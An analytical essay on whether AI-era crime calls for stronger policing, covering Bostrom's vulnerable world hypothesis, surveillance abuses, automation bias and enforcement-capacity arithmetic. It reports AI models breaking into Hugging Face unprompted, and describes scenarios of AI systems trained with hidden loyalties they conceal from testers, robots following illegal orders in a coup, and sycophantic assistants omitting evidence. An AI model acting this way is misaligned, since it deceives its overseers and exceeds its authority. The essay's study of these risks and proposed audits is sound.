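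Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon, and he leaves the overall balance of costs and benefits to others. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often miss this, and says Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of a biological discovery could kill billions. Bostrom's claim is a little broader. He says a general defence against Type-1 inventions would require worldwide surveillance, but this still depends on such inventions being possible.

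The tag also monitors only people, a limitation that Bostrom had less reason to consider in 2019. It could record someone typing instructions to an AI agent, but it would have recorded nothing suspicious before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because nobody had told them to. A state worried about AI agents would have to monitor computers as well.

### Is the world vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about Bostrom's paper, he writes that many people in technology believe this, but that he has yet to see a data series showing it for guns, bombs, poison, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do and did not find one. Sandberg noted that the heaviest weapons still need large support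 teams.

This is a good reply to anyone who says the world is already moving steadily towards easy nukes. It is weaker against Bostrom, who worries about a sudden discovery that past trends would not reveal. AI agents could also change the part of the pattern that depends on support teams, at least in hacking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could find critical flaws in every operating system and browser, and argues that someone misusing it could have taken down the American power grid. The ability to find the flaws is real, but the attack on the grid is his conjecture. Hanson's challenge to produce data still stands for physical weapons.

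Hanson also fears that "bad cases make bad law", a saying lawyers use to warn against changing general rules to suit an extreme case. It may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent against an equally unlikely one that it would cause. Bostrom wrote almost nothing about the second kind, saying that people already knew the downsides of stronger governance well. Hanson thinks that anyone looking for new benefits should look equally hard for new dangers.

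Michael Nielsen, a more sympathetic critic, takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way. Nielsen (2023), *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that ruinous technologies of this kind are extremely unlikely even if governance stays as it is. A cheap invention that wiped everyone out would refute the friendly view, but too late to be useful. Without such evidence, people mostly rely on intuitions from their own fields, and Nielsen suspects that physicists and economists have very different ones.

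He also shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable without knowing it. Fire would be almost unknown on a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere. But if magnesium dust covered the ground, someone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example does not show how likely such surprises are on Earth. It does support his view that danger depends on surroundings as well as on the invention itself. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. Vaccines or secure software could similarly turn a black ball grey, which supports part of the optimists' case for better defences.

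Another criticism is that the hypothesis begs the question. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who admires Bostrom's paper, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that it treats invention as a random draw whose results must then be policed. If uncontrolled conditions are the problem, he sees no reason to wait for a dangerous technology to appear before controlling anything. Researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and steer away from the worst. They would not need to examine every technology to do this, just as a mechanic can know which car parts tend to fail without watching them all.

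The comparison is optimistic, because mechanics have seen thousands of cars break down and nobody has seen a civilisation do so. Ćirković's objection does show how much of the conclusion comes from the definitions. Bostrom defines the dangerous condition partly as a lack of preventive policing and global governance, so it is unsurprising that his cure is more of both. The definitions cannot settle the remaining factual claim, that some future technology would be too easy to use and too destructive for any lesser defence.

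Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may create people who want to destroy civilisation. His main example is a character in a novel, so the evidence is thin, but the possibility matters. If intense surveillance doubled the number of attempts from ten to twenty a year, a force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would face a 2 per cent yearly risk that one succeeded, instead of 1 per cent.

### Black swans and agents that nobody can punish

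Most writers in this camp want something much less drastic than a Panopticon. The legal scholar Noam Kolt wants regulators to prepare for "black swans", a term Nassim Taleb popularised for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. His examples are the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that AI could cause events on this scale because its abilities often appear without warning and because it interacts with complicated social systems.

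Kolt does not expect companies to prevent these harms, because developers race to match their competitors and do not pay for harm that spreads across a whole society. Shavell's problem applies here too, since the victims are so numerous and the damage so diffuse that no one may ever sue. Kolt found that the American and European proposals of the time dealt poorly with general-purpose models, misuse by people who obtain AI tools, and damage to institutions. Legislatures have since acted on some of these gaps.

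He recommends that regulators use varied measures, so that one mistaken assumption does not defeat them all, and that they keep testing new ones and be able to expand them quickly. He also wants officials to give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. Hanson's warning about bad cases applies to that last proposal, since a regulator who thinks mainly about disasters could block a great deal of harmless activity.

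Kolt's argument also raises a difficulty for everyone who prefers control in advance. An official has to know roughly what is dangerous about something to require a licence for it, while a court awarding damages can wait to see what went wrong. If a threat is impossible to foresee, a specific safety rule is likely to miss it too. A varied portfolio of measures is a sensible response, but it does not guarantee that any of them will fit the event that comes.

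Scott Veitch, a legal philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks that even good preparation would fail, because AI is moving beyond the reach of law altogether. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) borrows the term "a-legality" from the philosopher Hans Lindahl to describe acts that fit neither the category of legal nor that of illegal. A court can decide whether a company broke the law by copying books to train a model, but Veitch believes that the decisions a trained agent later makes on its own are a-legal. The agent is not a legal person, has no intentions that a court could recognise and has no fear of prison, so applying the criminal law to it is pointless.

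He thinks authoritarian governments are no better equipped to cope. They can threaten a dissident or reward a loyal official, but an AI agent feels neither fear nor loyalty. He also points to agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money and computing power, which could leave a state with no company to pursue.

The horse is a poor example for Veitch's argument, because courts can make its owner pay for a broken fence even though the horse doesn't understand the law. They can hold a company liable for its AI agent in much the same way, and police can switch off a server without persuading the software on it to comply. Veitch's argument is stronger for agents without an identifiable owner, but in those cases it also counts against licensing, because nobody would apply for the licence. He offers no replacement and ends by calling for new thinking about law and politics.

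### A ban enforced everywhere

Yudkowsky thinks law can work, provided it takes effect early enough. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone because nobody knows how to control it. If he is right, punishment afterwards is meaningless. Engineers normally learn from failures and try again, but the first serious failure here could leave nobody alive to do so.

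*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that a local ban would be nearly useless. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, a company could build a superintelligence there, and people in other countries would be no safer. Similarly, closing 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of lives, because the remaining researchers would reach the same point slightly later. It rejects violence against individual companies or executives for the same reason, since others would take their place.

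He wants a treaty that would put all the specialised chips for building and running large AI models in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Countries would know the rule in advance and could easily avoid punishment by following it. If a state built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons.

This policy still relies on deterrence, but it threatens a different kind of offender over an earlier act. A government or company that needs billions of dollars' worth of chips has a great deal to lose and can't easily hide, so it is much easier to deter than a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The policy works only while the dangerous step stays large and expensive, so the cheaper training method that worries Kapoor and Narayanan could undo it too.

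Some people say that such a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that people once said the same about nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow their spread, without anyone having to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. This precedent gives some reason to think a ban could avoid tyranny, but less reason to think it would succeed, because, as Bostrom notes, nine states now have nuclear weapons. The world has survived those nine failures, but on Yudkowsky's own account it would not survive even one illegal superintelligence.

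Some readers also questioned Yudkowsky's confidence in states. One argued that governments often use force unpredictably, such as when prosecutors choose whom to charge. The same reader recalled that Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules the king had broken. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states, but a worldwide ban would also need many states that don't function well to take part.

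### Harms that wear institutions down

Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, claims in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and wider access to weapons. These harms will make each other worse, he argues, and together do much more damage than they would separately. The result could be a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. In his account, this could happen without a superintelligence or a single terrible weapon.

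The second claim matters most for police and courts. If AI-enabled cyberattacks take up most of a government's investigators and technical staff, it has fewer people to stop a terrorist group from developing a biological weapon, even if it could easily have handled either problem alone. Bales points to Covid-19, which at its peak left British health services with little spare capacity. He adds that false information could stop the public from agreeing on what the problem is, and that wealthy people may do little about harms they can protect themselves from. Rising inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state further.

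Punishment is weak under these conditions because courts deal with one case at a time, and each offence may look manageable while the whole system is failing. But early control needs staff too. Licensing needs inspectors and surveillance needs analysts, and they would be as overstretched as detectives if they had to deal with every harm at once.

Bales claims only that this sequence is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. In his notes he acknowledges that the interactions could also be beneficial. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and governments that use AI well might become more capable. He does not estimate which effect would be larger.

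One of the catastrophes Bales considers is extreme concentration of power, in which autocrats use AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep control for a very long time. Bostrom's remedy relies on the same kind of surveillance.

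## The case that stronger enforcement is the greater danger

Bostrom's freedom tags are hypothetical, but American police can already look up where a car has been over the past month, and federal agents use software to pick out drivers whom nobody has accused of anything. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson warned in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) that AI law enforcement may be pushing democracies towards authoritarianism. Civil liberties groups, libertarians and some researchers who study advanced AI disagree on most other things but share that fear.

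Laws and courts restrain a state, and so do the cost of watching people and the need for officers willing to carry out orders. AI could remove both practical restraints without any change in the law.

### When watching everyone becomes cheap

Following one car for a month used to take a team of officers, so police did it only when they had a strong reason. Automated number-plate readers record every passing car, whether or not anyone suspects the driver, and an officer can search the results later from a desk.

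In *AI and Microdirectives*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney imagined where this could lead. A microdirective, a term from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, is an instruction that tells one person how to obey the law in one situation. A computer might tell a driver how fast to go on a certain road that morning, detect if she disobeyed, and supply the evidence to prosecute her. Speed cameras already do part of this. The fine goes to the car's owner, who has to name the driver to avoid paying it.

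Penney and Schneier doubt that anyone could properly defend themselves against such a system. Courts have found serious flaws in breathalysers, yet defendants have spent years trying to obtain the software inside them. Penney's research found that personalised legal threats from an authority make people less willing to speak and act freely. One reader of the essay added that society would break down if police enforced every law all the time, because nobody wrote the laws with that in mind.

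That outcome would at least be visible, and voters who had all been fined under a bad law could demand its repeal. The change in the United States has been less visible. Police still choose whom to stop, but they have far more information on which to base that choice.

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes how the US Border Patrol chooses which drivers to stop. Cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, record number plates across much of the country. An algorithm flags cars according to where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Federal agents then ask local police to stop the car, and the officer finds a traffic offence to justify the stop. "There's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for," said a Texas sheriff's deputy who had stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man, after an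 overnight business trip. Deputies held Schott at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

Another driver, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, was carrying parcels to Mexico for a small haulage firm when an officer stopped him for driving 5 miles an hour over the limit. A search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him because he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his firm said came from its customers. Prosecutors never charged him. His employer estimates it spent $20,000 on lawyers.

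Border Patrol's parent agency says the cameras help it disrupt criminal networks and that strict policies govern their use. Former staff disagree about the results. One told Tau and Burke that he found contraband in 85 per cent of his stops once he had learned which patterns to look for, while an official from another region knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone.

A simple calculation gives some reason to doubt the higher figure as a general rule. Suppose 10 million people drive past the cameras and one in 10,000 is a smuggler. If the software flagged 90 per cent of the smugglers and only 1 per cent of everyone else, it would pick out 900 smugglers and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. For 85 per cent of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about 160 innocent people along with the 900 smugglers. These numbers are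 invented, and agents can discard weak flags before they ask for a stop. But any search for rare offenders among a whole population has this problem, including a search for Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

### The dispute over Flock cameras

The private company Flock Safety sells license plate readers to police and lets agencies search one another's data. Flock records 20 billion vehicle scans a month, according to The Flaw. American judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to search such a database under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches.

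In October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out evidence from a search of Flock camera records. A deputy had searched for a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned a month of locations, with more than fifty sightings in several states. The following month Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, reached the opposite conclusion in another case. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), Lewis held that the system provides only snapshots of cars on public roads, and that a court may not speculate about what it will become. *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's decision.

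Fifty sightings a month is about two a day, so Lewis has a point about the current network. But networks grow one camera at a time, and no single camera turns snapshots into continuous tracking. A court that looks only at present coverage might not see a reason to object until the tracking is nearly complete.

The uses of a database can grow as well. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that Flock, whose original purpose was to help police find cars they were already looking for, had started analysing driving patterns to suggest suspects. In May that year Texas officers searched 83,000 cameras nationwide, including in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital. He may well be right about their motives, but an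 officer who wanted to prosecute her could have run the same search.

Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders of Flock cameras can point to studies suggesting that the cameras reduce car theft. He also reports numerous cases of officers using the cameras to stalk women.

### Officers who defer to software

In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs taken from the internet. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

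In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Vagle uses her case to explain "automation bias", the tendency to trust an automated system over other sources of information, sometimes even one's own eyes. Researchers have studied this bias in airline pilots, and it has had deadly consequences. Vagle thinks AI makes it worse because its answers sound authoritative and officers cannot see how it reached them. He fears that the software will become an "accountability sink", where responsibility disappears because the police can blame the program and its maker can say it told the police to check the result.

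This is roughly what happened to Lipps. The manufacturer said that trained officers must corroborate any match independently. West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools, and changed their AI policy, but they did not apologise to her.

Vagle puts much of the blame on the secrecy of the software. But an ordinary inquiry into where Lipps had been that day would have cleared her, without anyone needing to understand the algorithm. A rule against arresting anyone on a match alone would therefore help a good deal, if someone outside the investigation could enforce it.

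Some agencies appear to have made it their policy to defer to AI. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) uses "synthetic suspicion" for cases in which AI itself creates the justification for a stop, search or arrest. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, uses ELITE, a tool made by the software company Palantir, to map possible targets and score how likely they are to be at an address. One officer testified that an ELITE lead had prompted a raid, but he did not know what evidence the lead was based on.

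ICE also has a facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democratic congressman, said officials had told him that officers are allowed to ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies someone as a foreigner. If his account is accurate, better training would not solve the problem, because the officers would be following instructions.

Errors with plate readers can become dangerous within minutes. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns against warrantless use of the cameras, found that in nearly two-thirds of the mistaken stops it analysed, officers realised their error only after pointing guns at innocent people. Frightening stops are more likely to reach a campaigning law firm, so the true share is probably lower. Victims sometimes get compensation. After one Flock error, a man named Upchurch reached a $35,000 settlement with the officer who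 had arrested him.

AI could also slant an investigation without making an obvious mistake. Tech Policy Press' *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement* raises the possibility that assistants trained to please their users will write summaries that favour the police, or leave out evidence that prosecutors must give to the defence. This is still conjecture, but independent evaluators could test it.

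Judges can correct such errors only if they know that software was involved. Tau and Burke found that Border Patrol proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras. Even a specialist may be unable to tell whether software was used. In Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance* (2026), a lawyer reviews the records of how police tracked one driver and cannot determine whether an algorithm prompted the stop.

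### Orders that nobody refuses

An officer who distrusts a computer's match can still decline to act on it. Soldiers and police can also refuse an unlawful order, and a ruler who tries to seize power illegally may fail if enough of them do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check and allow a small group, or even one person, to take over an established democracy.

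They have in mind systems much more capable than those of 2025, which could replace soldiers and outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking. A head of state might openly demand that such systems obey him. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a rival power hurriedly buys robots and trains them to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders because nobody clearly told them not to. Automating part of the army could be enough for a coup, since past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could stop other units from intervening.

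Another route is to build secret loyalties into AI systems. The head of an AI company could order its systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation would pass this loyalty on to its successor. The army might eventually buy one of these systems and test it, but the system would have learned to hide its loyalty. Davidson and his colleagues thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed in 2025, because it needed a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. It becomes easier as AI takes over that work. Finally, a few people might keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to build weapons or break into the army's machines.

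Human refusal is an imperfect safeguard, because soldiers have carried out many coups and police have enforced many unjust laws. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Forethought recommends building such machines, but admits that the rules would be hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what is legal.

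No one has staged a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on forecasts about technology. But governments would need to act on it before they hand the relevant jobs to AI, because afterwards the people who might have refused to take part would no longer hold those jobs.

### Relying on one company

A post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence describes how police and armies could become dependent on a single AI supplier without anyone planning a coup. Like Shah, it predicts that police will use AI against criminals who have it. The leading AI companies have been within months of one another, but if AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability. The state might then have only the leader's AI to defend itself with against that same AI.

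Keeping several companies at the same level makes a takeover by one of them less likely, but it creates other risks. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its systems safe. It also argues that when powerful hacking tools spread to more companies and then to open models, fewer people are needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. Wider access therefore gives more plotters the means to attack.

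A small dispute shows what dependence on a supplier can mean. The city of Plymouth cancelled its Flock contract after the company's cameras wrongly flagged a driver. Feder (2026), in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, reports that a month later the company still would not say when it would remove the cameras, so the police chief unplugged them. A chief can unplug a few cameras, but it would be much harder to disconnect one company's models if the force's patrols, evidence and emergency calls all ran on them.

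### What weak enforcement costs

Supporters of stronger enforcement reply that a weak state does not leave people free, because if police cannot stop AI-enabled crime, shops, companies and wealthy individuals will protect themselves under fewer rules. Penney and Schneier mention that retailers in New York, Britain and Australia already use facial recognition to identify shoplifters. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not apply to the New York retailers.

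Private force can also come from people who think the state has too much power. *Unless Flock is Reined In* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a growing trend of vigilantes destroying license plate readers. These examples fall well short of private armies and are weak evidence about what would happen if policing failed on a large scale.

Panic is another risk. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, the police raids start only after the first cities have been destroyed. A government that had prevented the first attack would have had less excuse for such measures. Panic can also lead to bad laws before any disaster. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson rejects calls to "future-proof" the law against AI and thinks the future needs protection from the law instead. His warning applies to both camps, since careless laws could come from fear of surveillance, as a ban, or from fear of crime, as a new police power.

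Weak institutions also find it harder to control their own staff. The Cato Institute (2026) cites officers who used location databases to stalk former partners as a reason to restrict the technology. But other officials investigated and prosecuted those officers, and a state that could not do this would have left the victims unprotected.

The danger depends partly on whether limits on the police can keep up with their tools. A warrant requirement would probably have stopped the Oklahoma search, because a California plate is not evidence of a crime. Deleting data quickly also helps. New Hampshire police must delete a plate scan within three minutes unless the car is on a wanted list, while Georgia police can keep one for 30 months. Outsiders can use search logs to see what officers are doing. The ACLU's Massachusetts branch obtained logs of Flock searches, and according to the ACLU of Maine,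 police across the country regularly gave "pattern of life" as the purpose of a search. Forethought proposes that armies buy AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Local governments also have some power as customers. The Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire while they sought better data protection, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026). The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped the company since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. But TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) also quotes Flock's claim that it has signed about ten new cities this year for each one that left.

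Limits that an agency enforces on itself have a poor record. In 2017 Border Patrol's parent agency said it might hide cameras during an investigation and remove them afterward, but some have become permanent. Counties in California and Illinois reported looking up license plates for the agency even though both states ban sharing such data with federal immigration authorities. Federal policies that barred officials from relying on facial recognition alone disappeared from public view soon after President Trump's second term began, according to a Wired investigation cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law*. Limits work better when someone outside the agency can enforce them, such as a judge who can exclude the evidence or a city council that can stop paying.

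### How to tell whether safeguards work

A lack of scandals would be poor evidence in favour of such a programme, because drivers flagged by an algorithm usually think they were stopped for speeding. Agencies would have to record what prompted each stop and publish how often searches found anything. Researchers could then compare those results with ordinary stops on the same roads. If 85 per cent of flagged cars turned out to contain contraband, the case for Border Patrol's programme would be far stronger.

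Police forces could directly test whether officers defer to software by slipping a few matches known to be false into their work and counting how many they reject. Axon's software for drafting police reports can run a crude version of this test by inserting nonsense into a draft to make sure the officer reads it, but the ACLU says departments often do not use such safeguards. It would also be a good sign if audits found most misuse before the victims did, and if the officers responsible lost their jobs.

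For more advanced systems, an independent team could build a hidden loyalty into a model and see whether the auditors find it. An army could have a real commander give its AI an illegal order during an exercise. A police force could cut off its main supplier for a week and try to keep working. Institutions would need to repeat these tests whenever the systems changed and during emergencies, when leaders have the best excuse for suspending them.

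## Can enforcement grow as fast as offending?

All three camps rely on an estimate of how much crime the police and courts can handle. Optimists expect enforcement capacity to rise with the threat, while advocates of early control think it will fall short where the harm is worst. People who fear a stronger state also need to know what would happen to victims if enforcement stayed as weak as it is.

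If police, prosecutors and courts can complete 1,000 cases a year, each dealing with one offence, and offenders commit 10,000 offences, the chance that an offence leads to a penalty is at most 10 per cent. The expected penalty is that chance multiplied by the severity of the penalty, so if the penalty costs an offender £20,000, the expected penalty is at most £2,000. If offences increase tenfold and capacity stays the same, the maximum chance falls to 1 per cent and the maximum expected penalty to £200. A legislature could bring it back to £2,000 by making the penalty ten times harsher, but this would probably deter few people, because offenders respond much more to the risk of arrest than to the length of a sentence.

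Many cases cover more than one offence. In December 2025 Indian investigators, working with the FBI, raided a call centre in Noida and arrested six people over frauds against more than 600 Americans, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It therefore matters whether offending grows because there are more offenders or because each offender commits more offences. Suppose 10,000 people commit one fraud each and the police can bring 1,000 cases, so each offender has a 10 per cent chance of facing one. If AI lets each of them commit ten frauds, the risk per fraud falls to 1 per cent, but each offender takes that risk ten times and still has about a 9.6 per cent chance of facing at least one case. His takings, however, may be ten times larger.

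If AI instead brings in 90,000 people who previously lacked the skill, each offender's risk of arrest falls to 1 per cent. Fraud becomes more attractive in both situations, but better detective work helps more in the first, because each arrest stops ten frauds.

### Safety in numbers

A lower risk of punishment can also attract new offenders, which lowers the risk further. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, Kleiman (2005) compared offenders to prey animals that are safer in a herd. When offences are common, they overwhelm the police, and the resulting low risk of punishment keeps them common.

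A simple model shows how this can happen. In it, 10,000 people could each commit one fraud a year, with potential gains spread evenly between £0 and £10,000. A conviction costs the offender £20,000, and the courts can complete 1,000 cases a year. Each person commits the fraud if the gain is larger than last year's expected penalty. If everyone offends at first, the risk of conviction is 10 per cent and the expected penalty is £2,000, so the 2,000 people with the least to gain stop. The risk for the remaining 8,000 rises to 12.5 per cent, so some of them stop too, and the total eventually settles at about 7,200 frauds a year.

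If only 2,500 people offend at first, the same courts can punish 40 per cent of them. The expected penalty is then £8,000, and only 2,000 people think fraud is worthwhile. The following year the risk of punishment reaches 50 per cent, and nobody commits fraud. The same people, laws and courts can therefore produce either a great deal of fraud or none, depending on whether the number of offenders starts above or below about 2,760. A rush of newcomers with AI tools could push the number above that threshold, and fraud would stay high even if the tools later disappeared.

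Extra capacity can have the opposite effect. If the courts in the first example could complete 1,300 cases a year instead of 1,000, fraud would fall slowly for about 13 years and then vanish, leaving the courts almost nobody to punish. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Kleiman (2009) writes that he and Beau Kilmer proved a similar result under fairly minimal assumptions about behaviour. More capacity can reduce both the number of offences and the total amount of punishment, and even a temporary increase can have a lasting effect.

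Kleiman advised police to concentrate on one offence or one place at a time, tell the likely offenders exactly what they will not tolerate, and punish it quickly and predictably. Once offending there has fallen, fewer officers are needed to keep it low, and the others can move on to the next target.

Offenders probably calculate less carefully than they do in the model. Studies typically find weak deterrent effects (Tyler, 2025). In one study of drug laws, differences in how people judged the risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Managers who run fraud centres as businesses may weigh the risks more carefully than drug users do, but that is a guess.

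Concentrating enforcement is also harder online. Britain's police run a month-long campaign against fraud every year. City of London Police's *Operation Henhouse delivers strongest results yet in landmark fifth year* (2026) reported that the February 2026 campaign led to 557 arrests and the seizure of more than £18.1 million. People in England and Wales experienced about 4.5 million frauds in the year to March 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics bulletin *Crime in England and Wales*. That is about 375,000 a month, or 670 for every arrest in the campaign. Most fraudsters could easily fail to notice it. Police could follow Kleiman more closely by targeting a single type of fraud, but online offenders can switch to another type within days, and many live abroad.

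### What AI can add to police capacity

Police can also increase K by using AI, as Rohin Shah proposed. If software removes 40 per cent of the work in each case, the same staff can complete about 1.67 times as many cases (1 ÷ 0.6). To keep up with a tenfold rise in offences, software would have to remove 90 per cent of the work, and a hundredfold rise would require 99 per cent. Tasks that still need a person, such as interviewing a frightened witness or deciding whether to charge somebody, soon limit how many cases the staff can complete.

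Greatly speeding up one task may therefore help only modestly. Suppose examining computer records, which AI did for Hugging Face, makes up 30 per cent of the work in an investigation, and AI does it ten times faster. The total work falls by 27 per cent, so detectives can complete about 1.37 times as many cases. If prosecutors and courts are no faster than before, many of the extra cases will have to wait.

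Police officers spend much of their working time on reports, but software that drafts reports from body-camera audio may not save them time. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized American police department. Across 755 reports, the software made no significant difference to how long reports took. A wider comparison of about 6,000 reports over a year gave the same result.

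This is good evidence against the sellers' claims for that product, but it comes from one department and from software that is now old. Better models may write better drafts, but they would not necessarily save much time, because an officer still has to check each draft against what happened and may have to defend it in court. Departments could save time by dropping that check, but they would risk more cases like that of Angela Lipps, who spent months in jail after police trusted a false match.

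### Complaints, losses and the AI count

FBI figures suggest that the number of offences has grown only moderately so far, at least among the crimes that victims report. Complaints to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, rose 27 per cent between 2020 and 2025, from 791,790 to 1,008,597, as generative AI became widely available. Losses rose much faster, from $4.2 billion to $20.9 billion, so the average loss per complaint roughly quadrupled to $20,699.

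Between 2023 and 2025, complaints about investment fraud rose from 39,570 to 72,984, while complaints about phishing fell by more than a third. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the losses in 2025. Offenders seem to be taking more money from each victim, which makes thorough investigations of large frauds more worthwhile than when a typical victim lost a few thousand dollars.

It is hard to tell how much of this AI caused. IC3 tags a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI, so its count of 22,364 may include scams in which the offenders used no AI. For example, a complaint about investing in a fake "AI trading robot" can count even if a person wrote every message.

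The tag also misses cases. Only 16 of the 3,611 complaints about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays, referred to AI. Yet Europol reports that ransomware groups are adding AI features to the services they sell to other criminals. A hospital locked out of its files cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The FBI reports that investment scams with a reported link to AI cost victims $632 million, out of more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams. It takes the gap as proof that many victims do not realise AI is involved, but the gap could just as well mean that most investment scams still work without AI. A steep rise next year in scams reported as involving AI would be weak evidence about what offenders are doing, because it might only mean that more victims had heard of deepfakes.

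### How few online crimes lead to a charge

IC3 counts complaints and losses but not prosecutions. *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), a report by the Washington think tank Third Way, estimated that only 0.3 per cent of reported cyber incidents led to any enforcement action. The figure is too old to describe policing in 2026, but it shows that online offenders faced very little risk of enforcement before generative AI existed.

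Britain publishes more detailed figures. The latest full set covers the year to March 2025. Police replaced their national reporting system in December 2025, so the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out its usual chapter on fraud. The table uses the previous edition, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. Computer misuse mainly means hacking and spreading malicious software.

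| England and Wales, year to March 2025 | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Offences recorded | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Offences sent to a police force to investigate | 50,715 | 2,202 |
| Offences closed with a charge or summons | 5,530 | 61 |
| Charges as a share of recorded offences | 0.45% | 0.11% |

Some of these charges concern offences from earlier years, so the percentages are only a rough guide to an offender's risk of being charged. The true number of charges is somewhat higher, because London's Metropolitan Police had trouble submitting its data and some other agencies do not have to report their results. But many victims never report a fraud. The national crime survey found about 4.2 million frauds in the same year, or roughly 760 for every charge.

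Most fraud reports never reach a detective. A national bureau screens them and sends a case to a local force only if there is a viable lead, as there was in about 4 per cent of reports. About 13 per cent of the fraud cases that forces closed ended in a charge, compared with 6.3 per cent of all recorded offences with a direct victim, such as violence and theft. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the bureau had already removed the frauds without a viable lead, but they suggest that detectives can do reasonably well when they have a lead to follow.

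A report by the Cyber Helpline, which supports victims, found much the same pattern. According to SecureWorld's (2024) summary, police closed 87 per cent of cybercrime cases without an investigation, and 98 per cent of cyber-enabled crimes led to no further action. "Cyber-enabled" crimes are older offences, such as fraud or stalking, committed online.

To give fraud victims the same 6.3 per cent chance of a charge as victims of other crimes, police would have needed about 77,000 fraud charges that year, 14 times as many as they achieved. To do this through software alone, the software would have to remove 93 per cent of the work in each case, and more if fraud increased.

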